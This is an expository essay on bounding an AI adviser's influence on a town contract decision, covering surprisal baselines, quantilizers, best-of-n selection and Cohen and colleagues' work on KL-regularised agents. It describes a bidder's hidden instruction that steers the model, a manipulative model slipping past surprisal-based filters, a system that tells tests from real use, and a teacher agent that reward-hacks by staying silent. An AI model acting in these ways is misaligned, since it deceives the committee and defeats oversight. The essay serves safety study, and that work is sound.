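Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a well-known example in which only ten of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is both a scout and a Canadian. The probability that he did not pay is 99 per cent if we count him as a spectator, 10 per cent as a scout and 33 per cent as a Canadian. The most specific class, Canadian scouts, contains only Alfred, so it provides no frequency.

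Part of this problem does not arise for a language model, because the committee can repeat its exact prompt as often as it likes. The narrowest class, which was useless for Alfred, can then contain 10,000 runs. Kolmogorov could not do this with *War and Peace*, because nobody could have made Tolstoy start again from the same state of mind.

The committee still has to choose a class that suits its purpose. Suppose bidder D hid an instruction in its bid document that makes the model recommend D in 99 per cent of runs. Given that prompt, "D" has a surprisal of only 0.01 bits. Now suppose the committee averages over the prompts it could have sent, that one in 1,000 of these contains such an instruction, and that the model answers "D" to the others in 1 per cent of runs. The probability of "D" is then about 1.1 per cent and its surprisal is 6.5 bits. The committee can therefore see that the answer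 is unusual if it averages over prompts, but not if it uses only the exact prompt.

Both probabilities in an influence bound must come from the same class, so the committee cannot combine the surprisal for its own prompt with the default rate for all the towns. The cases in a class must also have similar consequences. The results of recommending the last bid in another town are weak evidence of what will happen if this town hires bidder D.

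Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem becomes easier when people make many predictions. If two statistical models often disagree about which contractors will default, the default rate among the contracts on which they disagree will show that at least one model is wrong, and someone can then correct it. This could help a national agency with thousands of contracts estimate default rates, but Roth and Tolbert acknowledge that it does not settle the probability for one contractor.

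### A reference distribution that the system sets

No reference distribution compresses the model's answers better on average than the model's own sampling distribution. It also does well on some of the five tests as a basis for an influence bound. The committee can fix it in advance by recording the weights, prompt and settings, and can estimate the probability of a short answer. Any answer the model gives has a probability above zero.

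The model's own sampling probabilities fail the test of independence completely, because the system under examination produces them. Suppose a trained model always recommends D with the same manipulative justification. Its answer then has a surprisal of zero, and the influence bound is only a comparison of the 0.30 risk of default with itself.

A rule that blocked answers with high surprisal would always let this one through, yet it might block a useful warning that an otherwise careless model seldom gives. A system could also raise the answer's surprisal by spreading the same manipulation evenly over a million wordings, each of which would have nearly 20 bits. Surprisal depends on how often the model writes a particular text, which has no fixed relation to how harmful the text is.

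The sampling distribution also fails the test of acceptable consequences unless somebody has checked what the model's answers lead to. The committee can do this check because it can draw as many answers as its resources allow.

### What 10,000 answers can show

Suppose the model adds a written justification to each letter. The committee runs its prompt 10,000 times, and an auditor finds no false statement about the bids in any of the answers. If each answer had probability h of containing such a statement, the probability of finding none in 10,000 answers would be (1 − h)^10,000. This falls to 5 per cent when h is about 0.0003, so the committee can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.03 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of samples gives approximately the same limit.

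The sampling distribution is now a baseline with a known limit on harm, and the influence bound applies to it. For each letter, the risk that its justification contains a false statement is at most 0.0003 divided by the letter's probability.

| Letter | Probability | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.03% |
| B | 0.06 | 0.5% |
| C | 0.03 | 1% |
| D | 0.01 | 3% |

A direct count gives the same limit for "D". About 100 of the 10,000 answers recommend D and none of them contains a false statement, so the limit is 3 divided by 100, or 3 per cent. The auditor has seen fewer examples of rarer letters, and an answer with a probability of 0.03 per cent or less would have no useful limit.

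The same is true of any particular long justification, because its exact text is so improbable that it almost certainly did not appear in the sample. The committee can say that a new answer from this model has at most a 0.03 per cent chance of containing a false statement, and at most 3 per cent if the letter is D. It cannot use these figures to limit the chance that the exact words it receives contain a false statement, so someone has to check those words if they matter.

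The test covers only the source that the committee sampled, so the 10,000 runs must use the same weights, system prompt, temperature and truncation as the real run, with a fresh random seed each time. If the auditor had instead checked one answer to each of 10,000 prompts from different towns, the limit of 0.03 per cent would apply to the average across those prompts. A type of prompt that makes up one in 1,000 of them could still produce false statements up to 30 per cent of the time (0.03 per cent divided by 1/1,000). A system that can tell a test from real use could pass, and the result would give no assurance about its answer in real use.

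The auditor must also be able to recognise the harm. Checking a justification against the bids is easy, but a default may come years after the contract is signed, and the town cannot hire 10,000 contractors to see how often it happens. If bid D contained a trap that no expert could find, the auditor would pass all 100 answers that recommended it.

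## What the reader expected

Before opening the answer, the committee members put the probability that the model would recommend bid D at 0.05, so "D" had a surprisal of 4.32 bits for them. If the chair had already read an engineer's note in favour of D and put the probability at 0.50, the same answer would have had a surprisal of 1 bit for her. The figures differ because the readers assigned different probabilities to the same answer from the same model.

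Treating information as relative to the receiver fits everyday speech, in which a report is uninformative to people who already knew its contents. It also works without access to the model's probabilities, but it requires finding out what the reader expected.

### Guessing and betting

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes an early way to measure readers' expectations. A person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with the space counted as a letter, and learned the correct letter after each guess. In a passage of 129 letters, 89 guesses (69 per cent) were right. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

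In another version, the person kept guessing until the letter was right. Out of 102 letters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five. Shannon pointed out that a list of the number of guesses for each letter could replace the text. An "identical twin", who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the passage by guessing that many times for each letter. A reader with different expectations would decode the same list into different text.

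Since the numbers and the text carry the same information, the entropy calculated from how often each number occurs is an upper limit on the entropy of the text. Shannon also derived a lower limit, which he proved only for an ideal guesser, though rough calculations persuaded him that it held for people too. When the person knew the previous 100 letters, 80 out of 100 first guesses were right, and the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

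Some people guess better than others, even within one language. Kolmogorov reported that when one participant in the Moscow experiments did unusually well, less successful guessers suggested that the participant had telepathy with the authors.

The order of someone's guesses does not show how confident they were in each one. A reader who guesses E first may consider it nearly certain or only slightly more likely than A. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, therefore asked people to bet on the next letter at odds of 27 for 1. Someone who stakes half of their capital on the correct letter, which corresponds to a surprisal of 1 bit, ends up with 13.5 times their original capital. If people divide their capital according to their probabilities, their winnings give the surprisal of the particular text they read, as well as an average.

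The committee could also bet on the answer at odds of 4 for 1. A member who starts with £100 and divides it in proportion to the committee's expected probabilities puts £5 on D and ends up with £20 when the answer is D. The chair, also starting with £100, puts £50 on D and ends up with £200. The surprisal is 2 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the money grew, which gives 4.32 bits for the member and 1 bit for the chair.

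### Can a language model stand in for the reader?

Collecting bets takes time, and asking people to complete sentences is no easier. Oh and Linzen (2025) estimate in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that reliably comparing the probabilities of two unlikely words would need many millions of participants. A language model immediately gives a probability for every word, so researchers have tested whether its probabilities match readers' expectations.

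Researchers usually test how well a model's surprisal matches readers' expectations by using reading times, because people read predictable words faster. They first predict how long people spend on each word from simple properties such as its length, and then check how much the prediction improves when they add the model's surprisal. In studies up to about 2020, models that predicted the next word better also fitted reading times better.

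Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite. They compared 17 models from three families, with between about 124 million and 66 billion parameters, using reading times from 181 people who read stories and eye movements from ten people who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model fitted the reading data best, and the fit worsened with each increase in size. The larger models predicted names, other nouns and adjectives too well. Average surprisal on these words typically fell by more than 2 bits from the smallest model to the largest, but people did not read them correspondingly fast. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, later found that most models fitted best after about two billion tokens of training, far fewer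 than developers normally use.

Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch to the models' knowledge and memory. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", which many readers never knew or have forgotten. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas developers trained the model Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. A model also has exact access to earlier parts of the text. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) reports that in the extreme case, where people read a passage twice and the model had the first reading in its context, the model's surprisals fell almost to zero and no longer predicted reading times.

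A model calculates in layers and takes its final probabilities from the last one, but researchers can also extract provisional predictions from earlier layers. In a large model, these may be closer to a human reader's expectations than the final probabilities are. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) finds that surprisals from the internal layers of large models fit human data as well as those from small models, or better. Choosing the layer is a problem, however. According to *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), earlier work found that shallow layers suit fast measures, such as the time the eye first spends on a word, and deeper layers suit slower ones. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), which covers five languages, reports that the best predictor varies with the language and the measure.

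Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose a simpler explanation for the poor fit of large models. They compared the eye movements of 470 people with surprisals from ten models at many stages of training. The fit was nearly always best at the stage when a model's predictions most resembled simple statistics about single words and two- or three-word sequences. Readers typically leave a word within 250 milliseconds, probably before they have fully combined it with the rest of the sentence, so their reading times may largely reflect shallow predictions.

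If Michaelov and Levy are right, even a model that fitted reading times perfectly would not show what the committee members expected the advice to be. Their expectation of "D" comes from minutes or weeks of thinking about the bids. Readers also differ from one another. *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) finds that surprisal slows fluent readers less than others. Oh and Linzen describe a study in which some training on biology and physics textbooks improved a model's fit to experts in those fields, but too much made the fit worse.

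A stand-in that has more information than the members makes the calculated limit too low, which is more dangerous than too high. Suppose a language model used in place of the members gives "D" a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.05. The most that "D" could multiply the probability of default by is then calculated as 5 instead of 20. With the committee's own forecast of default, 0.034, the limit becomes 0.17, although the true probability of default after "D" is 0.30. For a choice between four letters, the members can avoid this error by writing down their own probabilities before they open the answer.

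### Surprise and learning

A reader may learn very little from a surprising answer. The members gave "A" a probability of 0.70 and "C" a probability of 0.10, so "C" has 2.81 bits more surprisal. But if they believe a default is equally likely after either letter, they learn the same thing about the risk of default from both answers.

To measure how much someone learns from an answer, one has to specify the question it bears on. Mutual information measures this, but only as an average over all answers. Neuroscientists needed a measure for a single signal because they wanted to know how much one nerve cell response reveals about what an animal saw. DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, showed that the commonly used measure had a serious flaw and proposed another. Both measures average to the mutual information, but they can give completely different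 values for a single answer.

Let X be the unknown fact, P(x) the reader's probabilities before the answer, and P(x|a) the probabilities after answer a. The older measure is the KL divergence between the two:

shift in belief = Σ P(x|a) × log2 [P(x|a) / P(x)]

The alternative compares the entropies before and after:

drop in uncertainty = H(X) − H(X | a)

Here H(X | a) is the entropy after one particular answer, not the average over answers.

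For the committee, let X be whether the contract will end in default, and suppose the members' forecasts match the earlier figures: 0.034 before the answer, 0.02 after A, B or C, and 0.30 after D. For "D", the shift in belief is

0.30 × log2(0.30/0.034) + 0.70 × log2(0.70/0.966) = 0.617 bits.

The entropy of the forecast rises from 0.214 to 0.881 bits, so the drop in uncertainty is −0.667 bits.

| Answer | Expected probability | Surprisal (bits) | Shift in belief (bits) | Drop in uncertainty (bits) |
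|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| B | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| C | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| D | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.617 | −0.667 |
| Average | | 1.32 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

The last two columns have the same average, 0.036 bits, which is the mutual information between the answer and the default. Yet "D" is the most informative answer by one measure and the least informative by the other. One of the values for "D" is negative because the members were almost sure there would be no default, and "D" made them much less sure. In 1965, Kolmogorov called it a paradox that the information from one particular value "may be negative", and accepted only the average as a true measure.

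An answer can have a negative figure without misleading anyone. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, a study of nerve cells, explains that early evidence of an unusual event increases uncertainty even as it moves the observer towards the truth. If bidder D is going to default, a forecast of 0.30 is better than one of 0.034, even though 0.30 is closer to an even chance and therefore more uncertain.

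The drop in uncertainty has the advantage of adding up over successive messages. Suppose an inspector's report then convinces the committee that D is no riskier than it first thought, and its forecast returns to 0.034. The drops are −0.667 and +0.667 bits, which add up to zero, as they should when two messages together leave the forecast where it started. The shifts in belief are 0.617 and 0.342 bits, which add up to 0.959, although the two messages together produce no shift.

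*Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2007) compares the properties of the two measures. The shift in belief is the only way of dividing the mutual information among single messages that is never negative. It adds up when the committee divides its question into parts, such as default and delay, but not over successive messages. The drop in uncertainty adds up in both cases, and DeWeese and Meister proved that it is the only measure that does, but it can be negative. Any weighted mixture of the two also averages to the mutual information, so there are infinitely many candidates.

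Bezzi gives the example of a brain cell that fires only when a rat is at one spot on a track. The firing rate varies at that spot, so knowing that the rat is there leaves more uncertainty about the cell's response than knowing that it is elsewhere. The spot is therefore the least informative place on the track when measured by the drop in uncertainty, but the most informative when measured by the shift in belief. Bezzi concludes that the choice of measure should depend on the question. A committee needs the shift in belief to find out whether an answer changed its forecast, and the drop in uncertainty to find out whether the answer brought it closer to certainty.

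The two measures agree for every answer if the reader initially considers all possibilities equally likely. If the forecast before the answer were 0.50, any change would bring the committee closer to certainty, and both measures would give the same positive number.

### The reader's forecast as a limit

The influence bound also applies to the reader's own probabilities. If P(a) is the probability the reader gave to the answer and P(E) the reader's forecast of an outcome before seeing it, then

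P(E | a) ≤ P(E) / P(a).

For the committee and the answer "D", this gives the earlier limit of 0.68. Applying the inequality to the opposite outcome also gives a lower limit on the forecast, so an expected answer can hardly change it. For example, if someone gave an outcome a probability of 0.50 and the answer a probability of 0.99, their forecast after reading the answer must be between 0.495 and 0.505. Surprisal is also an upper limit on the shift in belief, because no ratio in the formula for that shift can exceed 1/P(a).

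Unlike the bound on events, this one does not require that the system affect the outcome only through its answer. A reader who suspects that the adviser has inside knowledge can account for what its choice reveals when setting P(E | a). But the inequality limits only a forecast, which may be wrong. If bid D contains a trap that no member suspects, the forecast may stay at 0.02 even though a default is certain.

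The inequality also assumes that readers revise their forecasts consistently with their earlier probabilities. People do not always do this. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, readers changed their choices when only the wording changed. A persuasive justification could likewise move the members' forecast of default after "D" to 0.90, well above 0.68, even though that would be inconsistent with what they believed before.

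Even for consistent readers, an answer with a small surprisal can have a large effect on events. Suppose the town will sign a contract if and only if the model says "yes", and the members expect a "yes" with probability 0.99. The answer has a surprisal of 0.014 bits and raises their forecast of a signing from 0.99 to 1, but without it there would be no contract. Their forecast already allowed for the answer's effect, so the bound compares the answer with what they expected the model to do, not with what would happen if they had never asked.

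A surprising answer, on the other hand, may not change the decision. A model that can write freely might recommend abandoning the project. If the members gave that answer a probability of 0.001, it has 9.97 bits of information, but they may decide that the model has malfunctioned and hire bidder A as planned.

The measure is least suitable for a system that people distrust. Suppose the members are 95 per cent sure that the model will push bid D with a misleading justification, which would make the probability of default 0.30. Otherwise, they expect honest advice and a default probability of 0.02. Their overall forecast of default is then 0.286, and the manipulation has a surprisal of only 0.07 bits. The bound correctly limits their forecast after the manipulation to 0.301, but this limit doesn't protect them. As with the model's own probabilities, a rule that blocked surprising answers would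 let the manipulation through and might block the honest advice, which has a surprisal of 4.32 bits.

The reader's expectations also do poorly on the test of independence. If the model has recommended the last bid on the list for years, the members will come to expect it, and the surprisal of "D" may fall from 4.32 bits to 1 with no change in the quality of the advice. The members can fix their probabilities by writing them down in advance, but people often assign zero probability to answers they have not thought of, and such an answer would have infinite surprisal. For long texts, this limit is as useless as those from the other distributions.

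## A trusted adviser as the baseline

The members' expectations make a poor baseline partly because the model can shape them over the years. Using a human adviser who works independently of the model as the baseline avoids this problem. If the town has followed its expert panel for a long time and finds the results acceptable, the panel's probabilities for the four bids (0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10) and its default rate of 0.048 are enough to compute an influence bound.

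So far the committee has used the panel only to judge answers that the model chose on its own. It could also build the comparison into the system, so that the system is never more than a fixed number of times as likely as the panel to give any particular answer.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed a system of this kind for a 2016 workshop paper and called it a quantilizer. It needs a baseline, a score for each answer, and a fraction f. The quantilizer ranks the answers by score and keeps the best ones until their baseline probabilities add up to f. If the last answer would push the total past f, only the part of its probability needed to reach f counts. The quantilizer then draws one of the kept answers at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

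Suppose the model estimates that the town would save 4 per cent of its budget with bid A, 5 with B, 6 with C and 10 with D, and uses these estimates as the score. The table shows what a quantilizer based on the panel would do.

| Answers kept | A | B | C | D | Average saving | Probability of default | Limit on default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (the panel itself) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5.3% | 0.048 | 0.048 |
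| Best half | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 6.4% | 0.076 | 0.096 |
| Best quarter | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 7.6% | 0.132 | 0.192 |
| Best tenth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.300 | 0.480 |

The limits follow from the way the quantilizer rescales probabilities. The kept answers have a total baseline probability of f, so it divides each one's share by f to make them sum to 1. No answer becomes more than 1/f times as likely as before. If c(a) is the cost of answer a, and no cost is negative, then

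Σ p(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/f) × Σ q(a) × c(a).

For the best tenth, the expected cost is at most 10 times the baseline's. MIRI adds that for the best hundredth, it is at most 100 times the baseline's. The limit covers even costs that nobody has thought of, if their average under the panel is acceptable.

The committee's example is unfavourable to the method because the riskiest bid offers the largest saving. A quantilizer does best when many ordinary answers score nearly as well as the best, and only a few at the top exploit a mistake in the scoring. A random draw from the top tenth then probably misses those few.

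MIRI also discusses an objection to any system that settles for good answers instead of seeking the best one. Such a system might build an unrestricted optimiser and hand it the task, because this is an effective way to get a good answer. A quantilizer limits the probability of this action as it does any other. If the panel would hand over the decision one time in 10,000, a quantilizer that keeps the best tenth does so at most one time in 1,000.

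### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose the committee knows that the panel's answers do an average of k in hidden harm, meaning harm that the score leaves out, but doesn't know which answers cause it. A rule's expected hidden harm is greatest when all the harm comes from the answer whose probability the rule has increased by the largest factor. If that factor is t, the expected hidden harm in this worst case is t × k. If a rule sometimes gives an answer the panel never gives, its expected hidden harm has no upper limit, because that answer could do any amount of harm without affecting k.

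The committee can therefore control the worst case only by capping t. By Taylor's optimality theorem, the highest average score under a given cap comes from giving the best answer as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This rule is the quantilizer with f = 1/t. With a cap of 4, for example, no rule saves more on average than the 7.6 per cent in the table.

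The theorem requires that hidden costs are never negative. Suppose bid D has a hidden cost of £9 million and bid A a hidden benefit of £2.25 million. The panel's average hidden cost is 0.10 × 9 − 0.40 × 2.25 = 0, because the benefit from A offsets the cost of D. The theorem's bound, ten times that average, would also be zero. Yet the quantilizer that keeps the best tenth always picks D and costs the town £9 million.

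Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the guarantee to hidden benefits of limited size. If no benefit exceeds b, adding b to every cost makes all of them non-negative. Taylor's limit applies to the raised costs, and subtracting b again gives

expected hidden cost ≤ k/f + b × (1 − f)/f.

In the example, this is 9 × £2.25 million, or £20.25 million. The limit is valid but more than twice the true cost.

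Carey also works out which rule has the best guarantee under other assumptions. Suppose hidden losses are capped but hidden benefits are unlimited. In the worst case, every answer the quantilizer might give carries the maximum loss, while a huge benefit on an answer it has discarded keeps the panel's average acceptable. The committee might then just as well pick the highest-scoring answer, which can lose no more than that, or follow the panel. If hidden losses and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the panel has any guarantee. Contract decisions are probably closest to Taylor's assumption, since a bridge can turn out far worse than the bids suggest but seldom far better.

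### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games in which the score differed from the real goal. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the real goal penalised doing so.

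People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations respectively. Carey trained some networks to imitate all the demonstrations and others to imitate only the highest-scoring ones, then compared them with systems trained purely to maximise the score. The maximisers scored highly in all three games but did badly at the real goal. For instance, the car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers every time.

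Quantilizers had less success against plain imitation. In the hopping game, the quantilizer that used the best 1 per cent of demonstrations did much better than the imitator, while those that used larger fractions gained little. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. One of these, the pinball game, was the only game that satisfied the conditions of Taylor's theorem, so quantilizers failed to beat imitation where theory favoured them most. One reason may be that a network trained on a limited number of demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the approximation error.

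### Choosing the best of n

A simpler way to improve on a baseline is to draw n answers from it and return the one with the highest score. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) treats this as a basic way to build a quantilizer, though the two methods differ slightly. As in the earlier example with eight texts, no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the baseline, so with n = 100 the probability ratio is at most 100, or 6.64 bits.

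The usual formula for the KL divergence gives a smaller number. Let u be an answer's rank on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that all ranks are equally likely under the baseline. The best of n draws has rank u with density n × u^(n−1), which is also the probability ratio. The average of its natural logarithm is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, this is 3.62 nats, or 5.2 bits. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, and is 1.44 bits.) The formula assumes no two draws tie, so it overstates the divergence for the committee's four letters. The best of 100 panel recommendations is practically always D, and always recommending D diverges from the panel by only 3.32 bits.

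The figure of 5.2 bits does not limit the factor by which an outcome can become more likely. Suppose a harm follows only from the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent of answers. The best of 100 draws then causes it with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5 per cent. This is about 95 times the probability for a single draw, whereas 2^5.2 is only about 37.

| How someone might calculate the limit | Limit on the harm |
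|---|---|
| Largest ratio, 100 × 0.1% | 10% |
| KL divergence of 5.2 bits, used correctly | 62% |
| KL divergence used as an exponent, 2^5.2 × 0.1% | 3.7% (wrong) |

A quantilizer with f = 0.01 has the same largest ratio of 100, and its KL divergence is 6.64 bits. The KL divergences differ because the best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1 per cent of the baseline 37 per cent of the time, whereas the quantilizer always stays within it. The quantilizer has the higher average score for the same largest ratio, as the optimality theorem requires.

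In both methods, each further bit doubles the number of draws, so 10 bits take about 1,000 draws and 20 bits about a million. Jermyn doubts that they can compete with training a larger model.

### Is a quantilizer only a limit on output?

A quantilizer that keeps the best 2^−n fraction of a baseline seems to be about as powerful as a perfect optimiser limited to n bits of output. If so, anyone who considers short outputs an inadequate safeguard should think the same of quantilizers. The two halves of this argument depend on different assumptions.

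One half of the argument shows that the optimiser can keep up with the quantilizer. Take a long list of random draws from the baseline. On average, the quantilizer would keep one draw in 2^n, and the chance that it would keep none of the first 5 × 2^n is under 1 per cent. An optimiser that can see the list only needs to output the position of a draw the quantilizer would keep, which takes about n + 2.3 bits. This works for any baseline.

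The other half shows that the quantilizer can match the optimiser. If the optimiser's best n-bit output describes a plan, and the baseline gives every plan with an n-bit description a probability of about 2^−n, then that plan and those that score at least as well together make up at least about 2^−n of the baseline. Every answer the quantilizer keeps is then at least as good. But this assumes a baseline that produces plans by running random bit strings as programs, and human advice isn't produced that way. A plan to pay the whole budget into a stranger's account has a short description, yet the panel might never propose it.

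So the equivalence holds for random programs but not for the panel. Whether a quantilizer is useful also depends on which of the two is the baseline. A random text of 200 tokens has 3,322 bits, while a sensible one has a few hundred. A quantilizer drawing on random texts would therefore have to keep roughly one in 2^3,000 to produce sensible text, which would make its guarantee worthless.

With the panel as the baseline, the optimiser can do much less with its few bits. If the panel independently writes four drafts and a powerful system picks one, the system contributes two bits, and the probability of default is at most 4 × 0.048 = 0.192. If the system could use the two bits freely, for example to choose between four buttons that nobody had checked, its output would be just as short, but this bound would not be guaranteed. The low-bandwidth Oracle also depends on somebody having checked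 the list.

In the version with drafts, the system must also not choose or predict the random draws, since it could otherwise arrange for a rare draft to appear. Nor can it affect the outcome in some other way, such as through a flaw in the hardware. A system that searches hard for the best result may look for such a way, whereas a program that only samples and ranks has less reason to. The equivalence covers only what the two designs return, not how they work inside.

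### Where a trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems with reasoning about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even though nobody has examined any of the apples. The survey also asks where "trusted" distributions come from, and warns that performance seems to improve as one keeps adjusting f, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the committee's table, the savings rise steadily from 5.3 to 10 per cent, and only someone who already knew the default rates would see the danger.

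A real panel of experts has a track record, but nobody can ask it the same question 10,000 times. Developers would therefore probably train a model to imitate people and use it as the baseline. Jermyn suggests prompting a language model with a statement that the author is a good person who wants to accomplish a given task, then sampling what follows. The output would usually describe what such a person might do. But the model could also produce a plan from someone who merely believes they are good, since that plan would fit the prompt equally well.

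More selection makes this problem worse. The best of a million samples might come from the model imitating a biologist far more capable than any now living, or a deceptive AI system pretending to be one. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than its baseline only by giving up safety to the same degree. One reader replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that optimise without any baseline, and that they are safer than those systems if the baseline is safe. The reader thought the loss from filtering was fairly unimportant and worried more that the model's training data might not be safe to begin with.

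Very good imitation creates a different problem. Suppose a model is 99.9 per cent certain that the panel will recommend A on a given day. The other three letters then share 0.1 per cent, and any quantilizer with f above 0.001 will return A at least sometimes, and perhaps nearly always, however poorly A scores. The baseline could include more variation, since the panel might have recommended C if one member had read the bids in a different order. But someone would have to decide how much variation to include, and the guarantee would then apply to the resulting mixture instead of to the panel as it is.

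### What an imitator cannot rule out

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the baseline is a learned imitation of someone trustworthy. Language models are the main example, since the KL penalty in post-training keeps them close to a base model trained to predict human text.

KL divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. Training an imitator makes the divergence of the trusted person from the imitator small. To be safe, the committee would need the divergence of the final system from the trusted person to be small, and training doesn't ensure this. Suppose a town official never signs without a guarantee, and an imitator gives such a signature a probability of 0.001. The official's divergence from the imitator is about 0.0014 bits. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite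 divergence from the official, because the system sometimes signs without a guarantee.

A good imitator is trained on the official's behavior in a limited number of situations, which cannot establish for certain what the official would do in a new one. It should therefore assign nonzero probability to some actions that the official would never take. A system trained on a reward can then learn to choose exactly those actions.

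To find out how much this matters, Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the official's behaviour. It gives an explanation whose program is L bits long an initial weight of 2^−L, then adjusts the weights to fit the evidence. Suppose something happens for the first time, an event E. The theorem states that for any target below the highest expected reward the system could achieve, some policy beats the target and has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

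K(reward) + K(E) + K(target) + d bits.

K is Kolmogorov complexity, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The third term is the complexity of the target multiplied by the imitator's probability of everything that has happened so far. The limit doesn't depend on how the trusted person behaves or how long the system continues to act.

The proof constructs a rival for every explanation. The rival predicts the same behaviour until E happens and then switches to the reward-seeking policy. Its program is longer only by the code for recognising E and for the new policy, so its initial weight is smaller by at most a fixed factor. The two make identical predictions before E, so no evidence from that period can separate them. The imitator must therefore still assign the new policy some probability when E happens.

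Suppose an imitator learned from 1,000 panel recommendations, all for contracts below £10 million, and the next contract is for £12 million. The panel may always weigh risk against savings, or it may do so only up to £10 million and above that pick the largest saving regardless of risk. Both explanations fit the record equally well. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to specify, the imitator gives the behaviour it describes a probability of at least about one in a million. A system whose KL divergence from the imitator may be as large as 20 bits can then follow the clause every time, even if the panel would strongly object.

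The proof limits the probability ratio for every sequence of actions, and the limit on KL divergence follows from it. A loose enough cap on the ratio therefore has the same weakness, but a tight one still helps. If the imitator follows the clause once in a million cases, a quantilizer that keeps the best tenth can follow it at most once in 100,000, while a KL limit of the same size would again be much looser.

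More training data hardly helps. It makes simple events familiar, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe, but there is always another round number or first occasion ahead. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A system could imitate people faithfully until such an event occurred and then use its whole KL budget at once.

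The theorem shows that a dangerous policy can fit within the budget, but not that ordinary training would find it. It also concerns an imitator that nobody can build, because no program can compute its probabilities. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if unlimited careful reasoning has a problem, people trying to make real systems more careful and open-minded should worry about it. They also tested part of the argument on a real model.

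### The silent teacher

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a publicly available base model, to write conversations between a teacher and a student. The base model wrote the student's lines, and a second system, which started from the same model, learned to write the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a small program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as a reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

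Developers usually penalize KL divergence at a fixed rate for each token. Cohen and colleagues found this penalty hard to tune. Once a system discovered a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, but a larger penalty prevented it from learning anything. They instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, set at 10 nats (14.4 bits) in some runs and 20 nats (28.9 bits) in others.

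The teachers learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges take so few tokens that many fit into one conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its allowance at the start to establish mutual silence. After a few blank lines, the base model assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing used almost no more nats. This teacher also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, the teacher had too few to change the spacing and only partly succeeded in keeping the conversation silent.

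GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then judged pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the conversation from the system that had stayed closer to the base model.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against the 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against the 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

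Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens but kept the total budget the same, which halved the allowance per token. Despite this tighter limit, the teachers behaved no more like the base model. Their replies were empty about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A developer who reports a small divergence per token may therefore be describing a system that departed from its baseline early and never returned.

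The silence could come from the human data or from the model's imitation of it. If an agent always does something that its baseline does with probability s, its divergence from the baseline is at least ln(1/s) nats. Staying within 10 nats therefore requires s to be at least e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent is more than 10 nats from the people whose text the model learned from, although it is within 10 nats of the model.

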